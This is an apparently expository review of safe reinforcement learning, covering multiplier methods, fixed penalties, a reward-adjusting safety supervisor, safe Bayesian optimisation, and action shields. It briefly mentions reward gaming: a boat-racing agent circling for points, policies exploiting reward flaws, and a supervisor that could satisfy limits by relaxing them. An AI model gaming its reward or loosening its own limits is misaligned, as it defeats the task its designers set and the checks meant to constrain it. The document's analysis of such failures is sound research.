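With a zero gap, the right multiplier gives the optimal value, but the learner still has to find the right policy. For the delivery robot at λ = 1, the fast policy, the slow policy and every mixture of the two score the same, so the reward doesn't favour the even mixture that meets the limit exactly. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread, because an unconstrained problem always has an optimal policy with no randomness, while a constrained problem often needs a random one. Both policies can be optimal at the same multiplier only if they score the same.

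The guarantee for the standard update therefore concerns averages. If some policy meets the constraints with room to spare, and the learner finds the best policy for each multiplier, then the long-run average cost meets the limit with probability one. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most the step size times B²/2, where B is the largest deviation from the limit. For the robot that is 0.1 × 4/2, or 0.2. The guarantee does not cover stopping training at some point and keeping the current policy, which for the robot may be the fast one.

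This conflicts with the most natural reading of Tessler and colleagues' theorem, which is that the final policy stays within the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues classify that algorithm as one that complies on average but may keep switching between unsuitable policies. Paternain and colleagues' own convergence theorem does not resolve the conflict, since it shows that the value of the dual function approaches the optimum but does not establish whether the last policy complies.

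A designer could preserve the average by storing every policy from training and picking one at random for each run. For a large neural network, this means storing thousands of copies. Averaging their parameters is not a substitute, because the averaged network may behave unlike any of the originals. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep the update running after training.

Damping can make the last policy itself converge. Suppose the robot drives fast with probability p, which gives an expected reward of 6 + 4p and an expected cost of 1 + 4p, and the learner adjusts p gradually. The learner raises p whenever the multiplier λ is below 1, and the supervisor raises λ whenever p is above ½. Under the ordinary update in continuous time, p and λ circle the solution forever. A proportional term damps this cycle because its contribution to the change in λ depends on how fast the cost is changing.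 The pair then settles at p = ½ and λ = 1, which is a single policy with a reward of 8 and a cost of 3.

Stooke and colleagues derive the same damping effect for general smooth problems, and later work has strengthened the theory. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, cite a 2026 result by Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien showing that proportional-integral updates are equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, an established optimisation technique. If the damping coefficient is above some threshold, training can converge to any constrained optimum that satisfies standard regularity conditions, provided it starts close enough to that optimum.

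### Recent attempts to stabilise the update

Noise remains a problem even with damping. The supervisor estimates cost from a limited number of episodes, so the multiplier follows a noisy signal. With the gains used above for the delivery robot, an error of 1 in the measured cost moves the multiplier by 0.3, compared with 0.1 under the ordinary update. Because of this noise, Stooke and colleagues smoothed the signals for the proportional and derivative terms, which delays the response. Ramirez and colleagues still list noise and oscillation as the main obstacles to routine use, and note that the remedies add more settings to tune.

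Other designs change how the penalty responds to a violation, or drop the multiplier. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) trains a neural network to set the penalty according to the size of the violation, and reports stable training. *CAPO* (Liu, Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses no multiplier. When the cost is above the limit, its learner takes a step that reduces cost. Otherwise it takes a step that increases reward. If that step is likely to raise the cost, the algorithm first rescales it so that the predicted change in cost is zero.

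CAPO aims to avoid repeatedly raising reward until the policy breaks the limit and then correcting the violation, as some methods do. But its rescaling formula can produce a negative number when the reward step directly raises cost, and the learner then moves away from higher reward. The evidence is also thin. In one Safety Gym task, CAPO broke the limit less often than an older algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization, but earned less reward.

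### Constraints or fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties should not be the default when a requirement must be met. Their argument covers deep learning in general, and their main example of an alternative is the multiplier method.

A fixed weight may be unable to produce the right solution. Suppose the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε, which is between 0 and 1. The answer is the x at which sin x equals ε. If the designer instead minimises cos x + c sin x, any weight c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary. No weight gives the correct answer, which lies between the two. The multiplier method finds it, but only with damping, because the ordinary update does not converge on this problem.

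This argument is weaker in reinforcement learning than in deep learning generally. The zero duality gap rules out the dents that make solutions unreachable, at least when the learner can represent all random policies. Ties remain a problem for both a fixed weight and an undamped multiplier.

Ramirez and colleagues make a stronger case about tuning. A fixed weight determines how much reward the learner will trade for a reduction in cost, but the designer discovers the resulting cost only after training. In one experiment, they wanted a network to use half of its parameters. Finding a suitable fixed weight took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can meet the target in one. In another, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70 per cent to one class. They tried twenty fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage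 point of the target. When they used the same twenty numbers as step sizes for adjusting the multiplier, fifteen did. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. Adjusting the multiplier added about 5 per cent to the computation per run in the classification task and under 2 per cent in the other. Neither experiment involved reinforcement learning, where measurements of cost are usually noisier.

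Proponents also argue that a stated limit improves accountability. An outsider can check whether the policy stays within a limit of 3, and anyone who raises the limit to 4 has visibly relaxed the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight has the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

A defender of fixed penalties can reply that much of this depends on penalising all cost, including cost below the limit. For the failure penalty that Massiani and colleagues analysed, the limit is zero, so no permitted cost is penalised. For other limits, the designer can make the penalty proportional to the excess over the limit, and a finite weight is then enough. In the previous section's example, such a penalty makes the even mixture of fast and slow the delivery robot's unique best choice. Ramirez and colleagues exclude such penalties from their criticism. But the excess depends on the average cost over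 many runs, so it can't be measured from a single step. In practice the learner has to train on r while the measured cost is below the limit and on r − ρc, where ρ is the fixed penalty, while it is above. Something therefore still has to monitor the cost and change the reward, even though the penalty is fixed.

Some results also favor fixed penalty weights. When Calian and colleagues combined reward and violations in a single score, fixed weights of 0.1 and 1 did better than the ordinary multiplier method, although weights of 10 and 100 did much worse. Their tests included limits that no policy could meet, which put the multiplier method at a disadvantage. Someone also had to know that 0.1 was a good weight, whereas the multiplier started from zero.

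Ramirez and colleagues grant that a policy that meets a limit on training data may exceed it on new data, but reply that fixed penalties have the same weakness. A multiplier that keeps adapting during use can correct for changed conditions, but only after the supervisor has measured the extra cost. If rain doubled the delivery robot's cost under both policies, the supervisor would have no evidence of the change until the robot had driven for an epoch on the wet road.

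## The case for a supervisor that predicts failure

A delivery robot can make up for a few safety violations on a wet road by driving slowly afterwards, but a car can't undo a collision with a barrier. Mustafa and colleagues therefore designed a supervisor that estimates how safe the current policy will be and changes the reward when the estimated safety is low.

The supervisor adjusts the setpoint and the weight on every sub-goal, rather than a single multiplier. It therefore needs a forecast of safety and a way to search through many possible rewards, whereas a multiplier rule needs neither.

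### A reward with adjustable weights and a setpoint

At each moment, the learner pays a cost of

(x − r)ᵀQ(x − r) + uᵀRu

where x is the state, r is the setpoint and u is the control action. Q and R are diagonal matrices of weights, so this is the weighted sum of squares from the first section, with one weight for each of the car's four state errors and another, R, for the steering angle.

The lane limit of 1 m does not appear in this formula. With a weight of 10, the penalty is 8.1 when the car is 0.9 m off centre and 12.1 when it is 1.1 m off, with no jump at the limit. The supervisor can keep the car inside the limit only indirectly, for instance by increasing the penalty for all lateral errors.

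Only the ratios between the weights affect the policy. If the supervisor multiplied every weight by ten, every policy's total reward would also be multiplied by ten, and the best policy would stay the same. The designer chooses the permitted range of weights and setpoints in advance, and the framework assumes that this range always contains a reward whose best policy is feasible.

### Requiring progress as well as safety

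A car can often stay in its lane by never moving. To rule out this solution, Mustafa and colleagues also require the state to come within some tolerance ε of the setpoint before an expected settling time has passed. This is a liveness requirement, which means it requires something good to happen eventually. They suggest that such a requirement could have helped with the boat-racing agent that circled for points instead of finishing the course. If a car on a slippery road cannot safely reach its target speed, it fails the requirement, which indicates that the target is too high.

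But the supervisor also sets the setpoint. If it lowers the target speed to zero, a parked car meets the liveness requirement. The only protections against this are the designer's permitted range and a term in the later search that favours parameters close to the old ones.

The framework can also raise false alarms because of how it measures progress. It evaluates the liveness margin, which is ε minus the distance to the setpoint, at every moment, although the car only has to arrive by the settling time. If the tolerance ε is 0.2 m and the setpoint moves 2 m to the next lane, the margin immediately drops to −1.8 m, even if the car is changing lanes on schedule. Using the largest margin within the time window, as the robustness degree for "eventually" does, would avoid this.

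### The fitness function

The supervisor combines the safety and liveness margins into one number, ξ, and accumulates it over the future:

fitness = ∫ e^(−as) × 2 log(1 + 1/ξ) ds

The integral runs over all future times s, measured from now, and the discount rate a sets how much the distant future counts. Low fitness means safe under this formula, although parts of the paper treat a drop in fitness as a warning. A combined margin of 1 contributes 1.4 per second before discounting, 0.1 contributes 4.8, and 0.01 contributes 9.2. If the margin is negative, Mustafa and colleagues treat the fitness as infinite.

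Suppose a car has a margin of 0.5 now and the discount rate is 0.5 per second. If the margin stays at 0.5, the fitness is 4.4. If the current policy will reduce the margin to 0.01 two seconds from now, the fitness is already 9.6. A supervisor that uses only the current margin can't distinguish these two cases, and neither can the derivative term in a PID-controlled multiplier until the measured cost starts to rise.

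In practice the supervisor has no access to the future margins, so it has to learn the fitness of each state from experience. Because running the car from every state would take far too long, Mustafa and colleagues use the same idea as value estimation in reinforcement learning. A state's fitness equals the contribution over the next T seconds plus the discounted fitness T seconds later, so one trajectory provides information about every state along it.

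The equation in the preprint leaves out the discount factor e^(−aT) on the later fitness. If the margin were constant, the fitness would be the same at both times, so the printed equation would imply that the interval between them contributes nothing. The error is easy to correct, but the supervisor's alarm rule uses the same equation.

Mustafa and colleagues turn these observations into estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best guess and an uncertainty for a function's value at any point. The uncertainty is small near the data and grows further away. Their model treats fitness as a function of both the state and the reward parameters, so what the supervisor learns under one set of parameters also informs its estimates for similar ones. The model can also take inputs such as road curvature and traffic, which would let the supervisor apply its estimates to similar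 situations.

A Gaussian process cannot fit infinite values, so an implementation has to cap the fitness of violations at a finite number. A low cap can make a short violation look no worse than a long period near the limit.

### Two lemmas that fail

The robustness degree of several requirements together is the smallest of their margins. This minimum has a kink wherever two margins cross, so Mustafa and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. Two of their lemmas are false for the formula in the preprint: Lemma 3, which states that the approximation never exceeds the true minimum, and Lemma 4, which states that the two always have the same sign.

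That formula is −Σ log(e^(−ρᵢ)), where ρᵢ is the margin of requirement i. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so the formula simply adds up the margins. If one requirement is broken by 0.1 and another holds with a margin of 5, the sum is 4.9, and the fitness doesn't reveal the violation.

The usual smooth minimum puts the sum inside the logarithm, as −log Σ e^(−ρᵢ). For margins of −0.1 and 5, it gives about −0.11, which is close to the true minimum. It is never above the minimum, so it is always negative when a requirement is violated. But it can also be negative when every requirement holds, as with two margins of 0.1, for which it gives −0.59. Lemma 3 is therefore true of the usual formula, but Lemma 4 is not. The proof of Lemma 4 uses a property of the usual formula when a margin is negative and a property of the sum when all margins are positive, and neither formula has both properties.

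A sharpness factor k reduces the false alarms:

−(1/k) log Σ e^(−kρᵢ)

For n requirements, this falls short of the true minimum by at most log(n)/k. The table shows the result for two margins of 0.1.

| Sharpness k | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.59 |
| 5 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.09 |

The sign is correct once k exceeds about 6.9. Smaller margins need a larger k, about 70 for two margins of 0.01. As k grows, the curve bends more sharply and the benefit of smoothing disappears. The search for new rewards doesn't use derivatives, so the exact minimum may work just as well.

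Theorem 1 in the preprint links finite fitness to the existence of a safe policy, and it depends on Lemma 4. With the printed sum, a system that permanently breaks one requirement can still have a finite and even low fitness. Taking the exact minimum would fix this. Mustafa and colleagues published a journal version in the *International Journal of Adaptive Control and Signal Processing* in September 2021; the errors described here are in the preprint.

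The mistake may have done no harm in their simulation, because both margins there depend on the car's distance from the setpoint. When the car is more than 1 m off centre, the lane margin is negative, and so is the liveness margin unless the tolerance is larger than 1 m. But with unrelated requirements, such as lane position and distance to the car ahead, a large margin on one could easily hide a violation of the other.

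### Choosing a new reward

When the alarm goes off, the supervisor looks for parameters that restore safety while staying close to the old ones. It gives each candidate a survival score:

distance from the old parameters + log(1 + 1/(w − D))

D measures how much the candidate's predicted fitness function differs from the nearest one in a library of functions that represent safe behaviour. The designer can derive the library's first function from the safety requirements alone and add others learned in earlier conditions. The number w is the largest difference allowed, and the second term grows without bound as D approaches it. Lower scores are therefore better, but the paper's search algorithm maximises the score, so it has to use the negative of this formula.

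The first term is meant to preserve performance, but distance between parameters is a poor measure of lost performance. Multiplying all the weights by ten moves the parameters a long way without changing the policy, while a small change in the setpoint may change the policy considerably. The second term uses D, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are but not which is better, so a candidate that is much safer than everything in the library can fail the test. Mustafa and colleagues also offer a simpler rule that avoids this problem by requiring the average predicted fitness to stay below a threshold.

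The search for a good candidate uses safe Bayesian optimisation to keep the number of attempts small. It fits a second Gaussian process to the scores measured so far and uses the uncertainty of that fit to decide what to try next. Each candidate gets a lower and an upper bound, equal to the estimate minus and plus β times the uncertainty. In the following made-up example, high scores are good, the safety threshold is 0 and β is 2.

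| Weight on lane position | Estimate | Uncertainty | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 80 | 2.2 | 1.3 | −0.4 | 4.8 |

The algorithm first determines the safe set, which contains every candidate whose lower bound is above the threshold. A weight of 80 has the best estimate, but its lower bound is negative, so the algorithm cannot try it yet. Within the safe set, the likely optima are the candidates that could still turn out best. This excludes the weight of 10, because its upper bound of 0.9 is below the weight of 20's lower bound of 1.0.

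The algorithm also looks for expanders, which are safe candidates for which a good result would make some new candidate count as safe. For example, 40 is an expander if a high score there would raise the lower bound at 80 above zero. Among the likely optima and expanders, the algorithm tries the candidate with the widest gap between its bounds, which here is 40. It then updates the model and repeats. When the search ends, it chooses the safe candidate with the highest lower bound.

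### Reusing one recording for every candidate

Each candidate reward has its own best policy, which the learner must find before the supervisor can judge the reward. Training on the road for every candidate would be slow and dangerous, so Mustafa and colleagues use an off-policy method, which lets the learner improve one policy using data collected by another.

The car first drives for a while with a fixed policy and some random variation in the steering, and records its states and actions. Changing the weights changes the cost of each recorded moment but not what the car did. If the car was half a metre off centre with a steering angle of 0.1 radians, those two terms add up to 2.52 with weights of 10 and 2, and to 24.04 with weights of 96.11 and 1. For each candidate set of weights, the learner recalculates these costs, then fits the value function and an improved policy by least squares,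 repeating the fit until the value function stops changing.

Mustafa and colleagues prove that the result converges to the best policy for the candidate reward, provided that the recording contains enough varied samples and the policy that produced it keeps the system stable. The second condition is hard to meet because recordings made before the change describe the old dynamics. The car has to collect new data on the slippery road, with deliberately varied steering, while its safety is in doubt.

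The paper is inconsistent about whether the supervisor must run a policy to evaluate it. According to Remark 5, the supervisor can reconstruct from a single rich recording how the car would behave under any candidate policy, so it can assess even unsafe policies without running them. But Remark 6 describes each evaluation as a resource-intensive experiment with the controller in the loop, and in the description of the algorithm, the supervisor tests candidates on the real system.

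If recordings are enough to evaluate each candidate, the search need not stay inside a safe set, and safety depends on how accurate the reconstruction is. The best-known results for this kind of reconstruction apply to linear systems, such as the car model in the simulation, but the framework is also meant for nonlinear systems. If the car has to try each candidate on the road, safety depends on the search never picking a dangerous one.

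### The lane-changing simulation

Mustafa and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated car that changes lanes at 16 m/s (about 58 km/h). The controller sets only the steering angle. The setpoint for lateral position is 1 m for the first four seconds and 3 m afterwards. To meet the safety requirement, the car must always stay within 1 m of the setpoint.

With the original weights, the car changed lanes cleanly in the first run, where the dynamics stayed the same. In the second run, the dynamics changed at four seconds and the car left its lane. The predicted fitness rose as the car approached and passed the limit. In the third run, the supervisor found new weights, the car stayed in its lane after the change, and the predicted fitness settled near zero.

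| Sub-goal | Original weight | New weight | Original ratio to steering | New ratio to steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral position | 10 | 96.11 | 5 | 96.11 |
| Heading | 10 | 1.2 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Slip angle | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Rate of turn | 10 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Steering angle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Relative to steering, the new reward puts about 19 times as much weight on lateral position and much less on everything else. The learner will therefore accept sharper steering, more slip and faster turning to stay near the lane centre. This makes sense when the only safety requirement concerns lateral position, but the test cannot show whether the extra slip would cause a skid, because the car model assumes constant tyre stiffness and so its tyres never lose grip. On a real wet road, a controller that tolerates more slip might make the car skid, and the supervisor would have no requirement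 to prevent it.

The new weights also illustrate the problem with measuring distance between parameters. They are about 87 away from the old ones, but dividing them all by roughly 9 would give the same policy at a distance of only 17. The search should have returned these smaller weights unless the permitted range excluded them. The range may well have had a lower limit of 1, since two of the new weights are exactly 1.

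Mustafa and colleagues report that the adapted car changed lanes without violating any constraint. That can't be true of the requirement as they state it, because when the setpoint jumps from 1 m to 3 m, a car in the old lane is 2 m from the new setpoint, twice the permitted distance, whatever its policy. The claim is plausible if the requirement doesn't apply during the lane change.

A more important gap is that the paper doesn't report how the new weights perform under the original dynamics. If those weights work in both conditions, the designer could have used them from the start, and the example would show only that the original weights were badly chosen. To justify a supervisor, the example must be one in which no single set of weights is good enough in all conditions. The paper also doesn't compare the supervisor with a multiplier or a failure penalty.

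The paper also doesn't report the size of the change in dynamics, how many candidates the supervisor tried, or how long it took to find the new weights. The fitness model was trained before the run, so the test would be less informative about unforeseen changes if the training data already included the altered dynamics. The reported adaptation changed only the weights, and the setpoint moved only as part of the planned lane change. The road-friction example, in which the supervisor lowers the target speed, remains untested.

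### How far the search's safety guarantee holds

Safe Bayesian optimisation comes with a proof that, with a high probability chosen in advance, it never tries an unsafe candidate. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines how well this guarantee holds in practice for SafeOpt, the algorithm that introduced this type of search, and its many variants.

The guarantee depends on the true score staying between the lower and upper bounds for every candidate throughout the search. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), for example, assumes this in its proof that the safe set expands correctly. The bounds depend on β. In the example above, the weight of 80 is allowed with β = 1.5 but off limits with β = 2, and with β = 3 the weight of 40 is off limits too.

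The theory specifies a sufficient value for β. It combines a term for measurement noise with the norm of the unknown score function, which roughly measures how large and uneven the function is. But the norm is hard to know before measuring the function, and the resulting bounds can be so wide that the algorithm cannot explore at all. In the example, every candidate fails the test with β = 10, including the weight of 10. According to Fiedler and colleagues, all the implementations they knew of therefore used simple guesses for β, such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee.

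They then measured the effect of such a guess. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the theory requires a β above 10, and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the true function left its bounds in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, though this number varied widely between functions. They also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, always from a safe starting point. It tried at least one unsafe candidate in 2,862 runs, or about 29 per cent.

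The figure comes from artificial functions, so it does not predict results for cars, but it shows that the usual shortcut can fail badly even with a well-chosen model and a safe start. Successful experiments with robots don't settle the matter, since a rule of thumb can work on several robots and still fail on the next. Because β is the main safety mechanism, a designer who tunes it by trial and error on the real system risks the failures it should prevent.

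Mustafa and colleagues list β = 2 without explanation in the table of vehicle parameters for their simulation. They use β for both the confidence factor in the search and the threshold in the alarm rule. If the listed value is the confidence factor, it is the same guess that Fiedler and colleagues tested.

The survival score also violates a requirement of the theory, that the score function have a finite norm, which rules out functions that grow without bound. The logarithm in the survival score grows without bound as a candidate approaches the limit w, and it is undefined beyond w. The designer could fix this by capping the score, or by running the search on the fitness itself, which would also have to be capped.

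Fiedler and colleagues propose three replacements. One keeps the original method but calculates β from recent theory, although it still needs an upper bound on the norm. Another, LoSBO, bases its safety guarantee on a Lipschitz constant instead of that bound. This constant is the fastest rate at which the score can change as the parameters change. If a candidate is certain to score at least 0.5 above the threshold and the score can change by at most 0.1 per unit of weight, then every weight within 5 units is also safe. Engineers can often reason about this rate more easily than about an abstract norm, but they still have to know it in advance, because they could only estimate it from experiments that are already safe.

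Their third algorithm can handle moderately many parameters because it doesn't search a list of discrete candidates, as SafeOpt does. The car has five weights even without the setpoint, so 20 possible values for each would put 3.2 million combinations on that list.

None of these remedies provides a safe starting point. SafeOpt begins with at least one candidate known to be safe. The supervisor begins its search because the current parameters may no longer be safe, so unless the alarm comes early, the supervisor may have no safe candidate to start from. The designer could keep a very cautious set of parameters in reserve, but it would have to be safe under conditions nobody foresaw. The theory also assumes that the score function stays the same during the search. If the road is still getting wetter, earlier measurements may make a candidate look safer than it now is.

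Time is also limited. If each trial took five seconds, the car would cover 80 m per trial and 800 m in a search of ten trials. A search on recorded data could be much faster, but its safety would again depend on the reconstruction.

### Later supervisors

Mazouchi, Nageshrao and Modares developed the idea further in *Conflict-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where the supervisor plans its changes to the reward several steps ahead. It uses receding-horizon control, which means it plans for a limited period, carries out only the first part of the plan, and then plans again with new information. Its model predicts how the learner will respond to a change in the reward by building possible future sequences of settings and responses from a limited number of past ones.

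This improves on the 2021 framework because the supervisor accounts for how the learner reacts instead of judging each new reward in isolation. The supervisor also works more slowly than the learner, for much the same reason that multiplier methods use separate time scales. According to the paper, this arrangement guarantees a safe policy with bounded cost, but it has been tested only in simulation. The supervisor's predictions depend on past sequences, which may include none that resemble a new kind of failure.

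This supervisor can adjust safety boundaries as well as performance weights when requirements conflict. If a car cannot stay within 1 m of the lane centre and also keep 2 m away from a stopped lorry, something has to be adjusted, and allowing a slightly larger lane offset may be the right choice. But a system that can change its own limits can also satisfy them by relaxing them, without making the car any safer. To keep the accountability that explicit limits offer, the designer would have to lock the boundaries that must never change and record every change to the others.

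The same group's *A Risk-Averse Preview-based Q-Learning Algorithm* (Mazouchi, Nageshrao and Modares, 2021) divides a multi-lane road into a finite set of states. Its supervisor is a risk module that uses sensor information about the road ahead to give each state a reward, and updates these rewards as the traffic changes. It can lower the reward for a lane blocked by a vehicle before the car has any bad experience there. This foresight doesn't depend on learned fitness, but it covers only hazards that the sensors can detect, which may not include a loss of tyre grip.

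*Equipping With Cognition* (Yang, Feng and Yu, 2026) presents MMOSRL, a system close to the original framework. Its supervisor has a knowledge component that divides safety into measurable features, a monitoring component that evaluates them in real time, and a reflection component that adapts the reward. When a normalised survival score indicates that safety is deteriorating, the system uses safe Bayesian optimisation to search a restricted range of reward parameters. Yang and colleagues tested it in simulated traffic, a harder setting than a single lane change, and report fewer collisions than with an earlier method.

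They also state that the agent can adjust to new safety requirements without retraining. A new reward does not change a policy by itself, so they probably mean either that training doesn't have to start from scratch, or that the policy takes the reward weights as an input and has already learned to respond to them. In the second case, the supervisor could change the car's behaviour almost immediately, but only within the range of weights covered in training. Because the method relies on safe Bayesian optimisation, the questions Fiedler and colleagues raise apply here too.

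Other researchers use similar two-level designs for purposes besides safety. In *MIRA* (Zhang, Xu and Sun, 2025), a large language model writes the reward as computer code. An inner loop trains the policy together with a network that combines the reward's components to match the task's true outcomes, which are available only occasionally. An outer loop monitors the training for problems, such as stalled exploration or a policy that exploits flaws in the reward, and prompts the language model to revise the code when it detects one.

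This supervisor can change the structure of the reward, whereas the one by Mustafa and colleagues can only change its numbers. If the car's reward had no term for tyre grip, a language model could add one. In tests on simulated robots, *MIRA* corrected flawed initial rewards and learned faster and better than other methods of reward design. But it was meant to improve learning, and a bad revision in a simulator wastes only computing time. For a car on the road, the lack of a safe set would be a serious drawback, because the effect of new code is much harder to bound reliably than the effect of a changed weight.

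A supervisor can also regulate the learning process instead of changing the reward. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) describes a layer that monitors the learner's stability, restrains learning when the signals look unreliable, and then gradually restores trust. In experiments with corrupted rewards, this layer substantially reduced failures late in training. It protects against an unreliable reward signal, whereas on the slippery road the signal is accurate but rewards the wrong behaviour.

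Later work weakens one of the reasons Mustafa and colleagues gave for keeping temporal logic out of the reward, which was that it produces sparse feedback. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, by Adalat and Belardinelli, constructs monitors that turn a logical requirement into a steady stream of graded rewards during training. A learner could then receive the safety requirement directly, in the same detail as any other goal. The other reason still holds, because a formula about lane position doesn't cover energy or travel time, and somebody would have to decide how to weigh these goals against each other.

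## The case for overriding unsafe actions instead

The main argument for enforcing safety on actions is that a filter can replace an unsafe action, such as a dangerous steering command, before it takes effect. A supervisor that changes the reward leaves the old policy in control until the learner has a replacement. That may be too late for a car sliding towards the edge of its lane, because an unsafe action can do harm at once.

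### Four steps before a new reward takes effect

The supervisor designed by Mustafa and colleagues first has to detect the change. It compares the fitness it predicted with the fitness implied by the latest safety margins, and raises an alarm only when the discrepancy over a time window passes a threshold. If nothing it can observe, such as the curvature of the road, explains the discrepancy, it also has to relearn or fine-tune its fitness model. Then it has to choose a new reward, and the learner has to relearn the policy. These two steps overlap because each candidate reward needs its own policy. Finally, the learner deploys the new policy, which has to start from wherever the old one left the car.

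Suppose the car is 0.4 m inside its limit and drifting outwards at 0.5 m/s. It will cross the limit in 0.8 seconds. If detection takes half a second and the search and relearning take two more seconds, the car will be 0.85 m beyond the limit when the new policy takes over. By then it may have left the viable states, in which case no policy can save it. A filter that checks commands 20 times a second can intervene within 0.05 seconds.

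A supervisor that predicts failure starts this process earlier, but only if its forecasts hold in the new conditions. The multiplier method has a longer lag because it waits for measured violations. Fixed penalties also take effect late during training. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) points out that a learner has to break a constraint many times before the penalty lowers its value estimates for the states that lead to the violation.

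### Building a shield from a specification

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a filter, which they call a shield, before training begins. The designer supplies a safety requirement and an abstraction of the system. The requirement is written in linear temporal logic, a relative of signal temporal logic that uses true-or-false statements at discrete steps. The abstraction is a coarse, finite-state model that must allow for everything the real system might do.

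Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The learner's task is to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

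An algorithm combines the requirement and the abstraction into a game between the controller and its environment. It starts with all the safe states and repeatedly removes any state where the environment has a move that forces the controller out of the remaining set. The states left at the end form the winning region. They correspond to the viable states in Massiani and colleagues' theorem, except that the controller must be able to stay safe under the worst behaviour the abstraction allows. The shield permits exactly the actions that lead to a state in the winning region.

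For the tank, the game has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. It keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose up to 3 litres after it closes. Both thresholds leave a margin before the limits of 0 and 100 litres. The shield blocks an action only if some behaviour consistent with the abstraction could then force a violation, so it interferes no more than necessary.

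A designer can place the shield before or after the learner. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the learner propose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe, so it also works with a policy that has finished learning. If the learner ranks several actions, the shield executes the first safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a car simulation, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. Computing the shield took two seconds or less in the grid worlds, the car simulation and the water tank. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations without changing the score.

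### Projecting an action onto a safe set

A shield of this kind suits systems with a manageable number of abstract states and actions. Dalal and colleagues designed their filter, called a safety layer, for continuous actions such as engine thrust. It monitors safety signals, which are measurable quantities such as temperature or distance to a wall, and predicts how each will change over one step:

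next signal ≈ c + gᵀa

Here c is the current signal, a is the action, and g is how much the signal changes per unit of each component of the action. A small neural network calculates g from the state, so the model is linear in the action but can be nonlinear in the state. Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task.

If the policy proposes action μ, the layer looks for the closest action that keeps every signal i within its limit Cᵢ:

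minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to cᵢ + gᵢᵀa ≤ Cᵢ for every i

A general solver could handle this at each step, but there is a simple formula if at most one constraint requires a correction at a time. The smallest sufficient change is directly against g, since that direction lowers the signal most per unit of change. Moving by λg lowers it by λgᵀg, so λ must equal the predicted excess divided by gᵀg:

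λ = max(0, (c + gᵀμ − C) / gᵀg)

a* = μ − λg

Suppose a spacecraft's policy proposes a thrust of 1 on each of two engines. The current signal is 0.5, the limit is 1, and g is (0.3, 0.4). The predicted signal is 1.2, which is 0.2 too high. Dividing this excess by gᵀg = 0.25 gives λ = 0.8, so the layer reduces the thrusts to 0.76 and 0.68, which lowers the predicted signal to exactly 1. The layer cuts the second engine's thrust more because that engine has more effect on the signal.

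This λ is a Lagrange multiplier, like the weight on cost in the multiplier method, but the safety layer recalculates it for every action instead of building it up over epochs of violations.

With several constraints, the layer calculates a λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ. This could fail in a corner, where steering away from one wall might push the craft into another, although Dalal and colleagues report no such trouble in their tests. A more basic limitation is that the layer predicts only one step ahead. It therefore needs a safety margin, and in the tests it began correcting at a fixed distance from each wall. A fixed margin is reasonable for systems that move slowly or respond quickly. But a heavy vehicle's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so a margin that works at low speed can be far too small at high speed.

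### The safety layer against a fixed penalty

Dalal and colleagues compared three learners in two simulated settings. In the first, the learner set the velocity of a ball that had to follow a moving target in one or three dimensions without leaving a bounded region. In the second, the learner controlled the engines of a spaceship that had to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena without touching the walls.

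Dalal and colleagues compared three learners. The plain learner had no protection. The second received a penalty whenever it came too close to a boundary, −1 for the ball and −1,000 for the spaceship. Dalal and colleagues tried six widths for this penalised margin and used the best one in each task. The third had the safety layer. The researchers trained each learner ten times per task and ran an evaluation episode after every training episode to count violations.

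| Task | Plain learner | Fixed penalty near boundaries | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, one dimension | Reasonable return, with violations | Better return, still with violations | Highest return, no violations |
| Ball, three dimensions | Reasonable return only in the best runs, with violations | Better return, still with violations | Highest return, no violations |
| Spaceship, corridor and arena | No useful policy, with violations | Strongly negative return, with violations | Fast learning, no violations |

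The safety layer had no violations in any of its 40 training runs. That count excludes the earlier data-collection episodes, which used random actions and could end in a violation. Dalal and colleagues defend this approach by saying that real plants often have a cautious backup controller that takes over near the limits, so data collection would stop before any damage.

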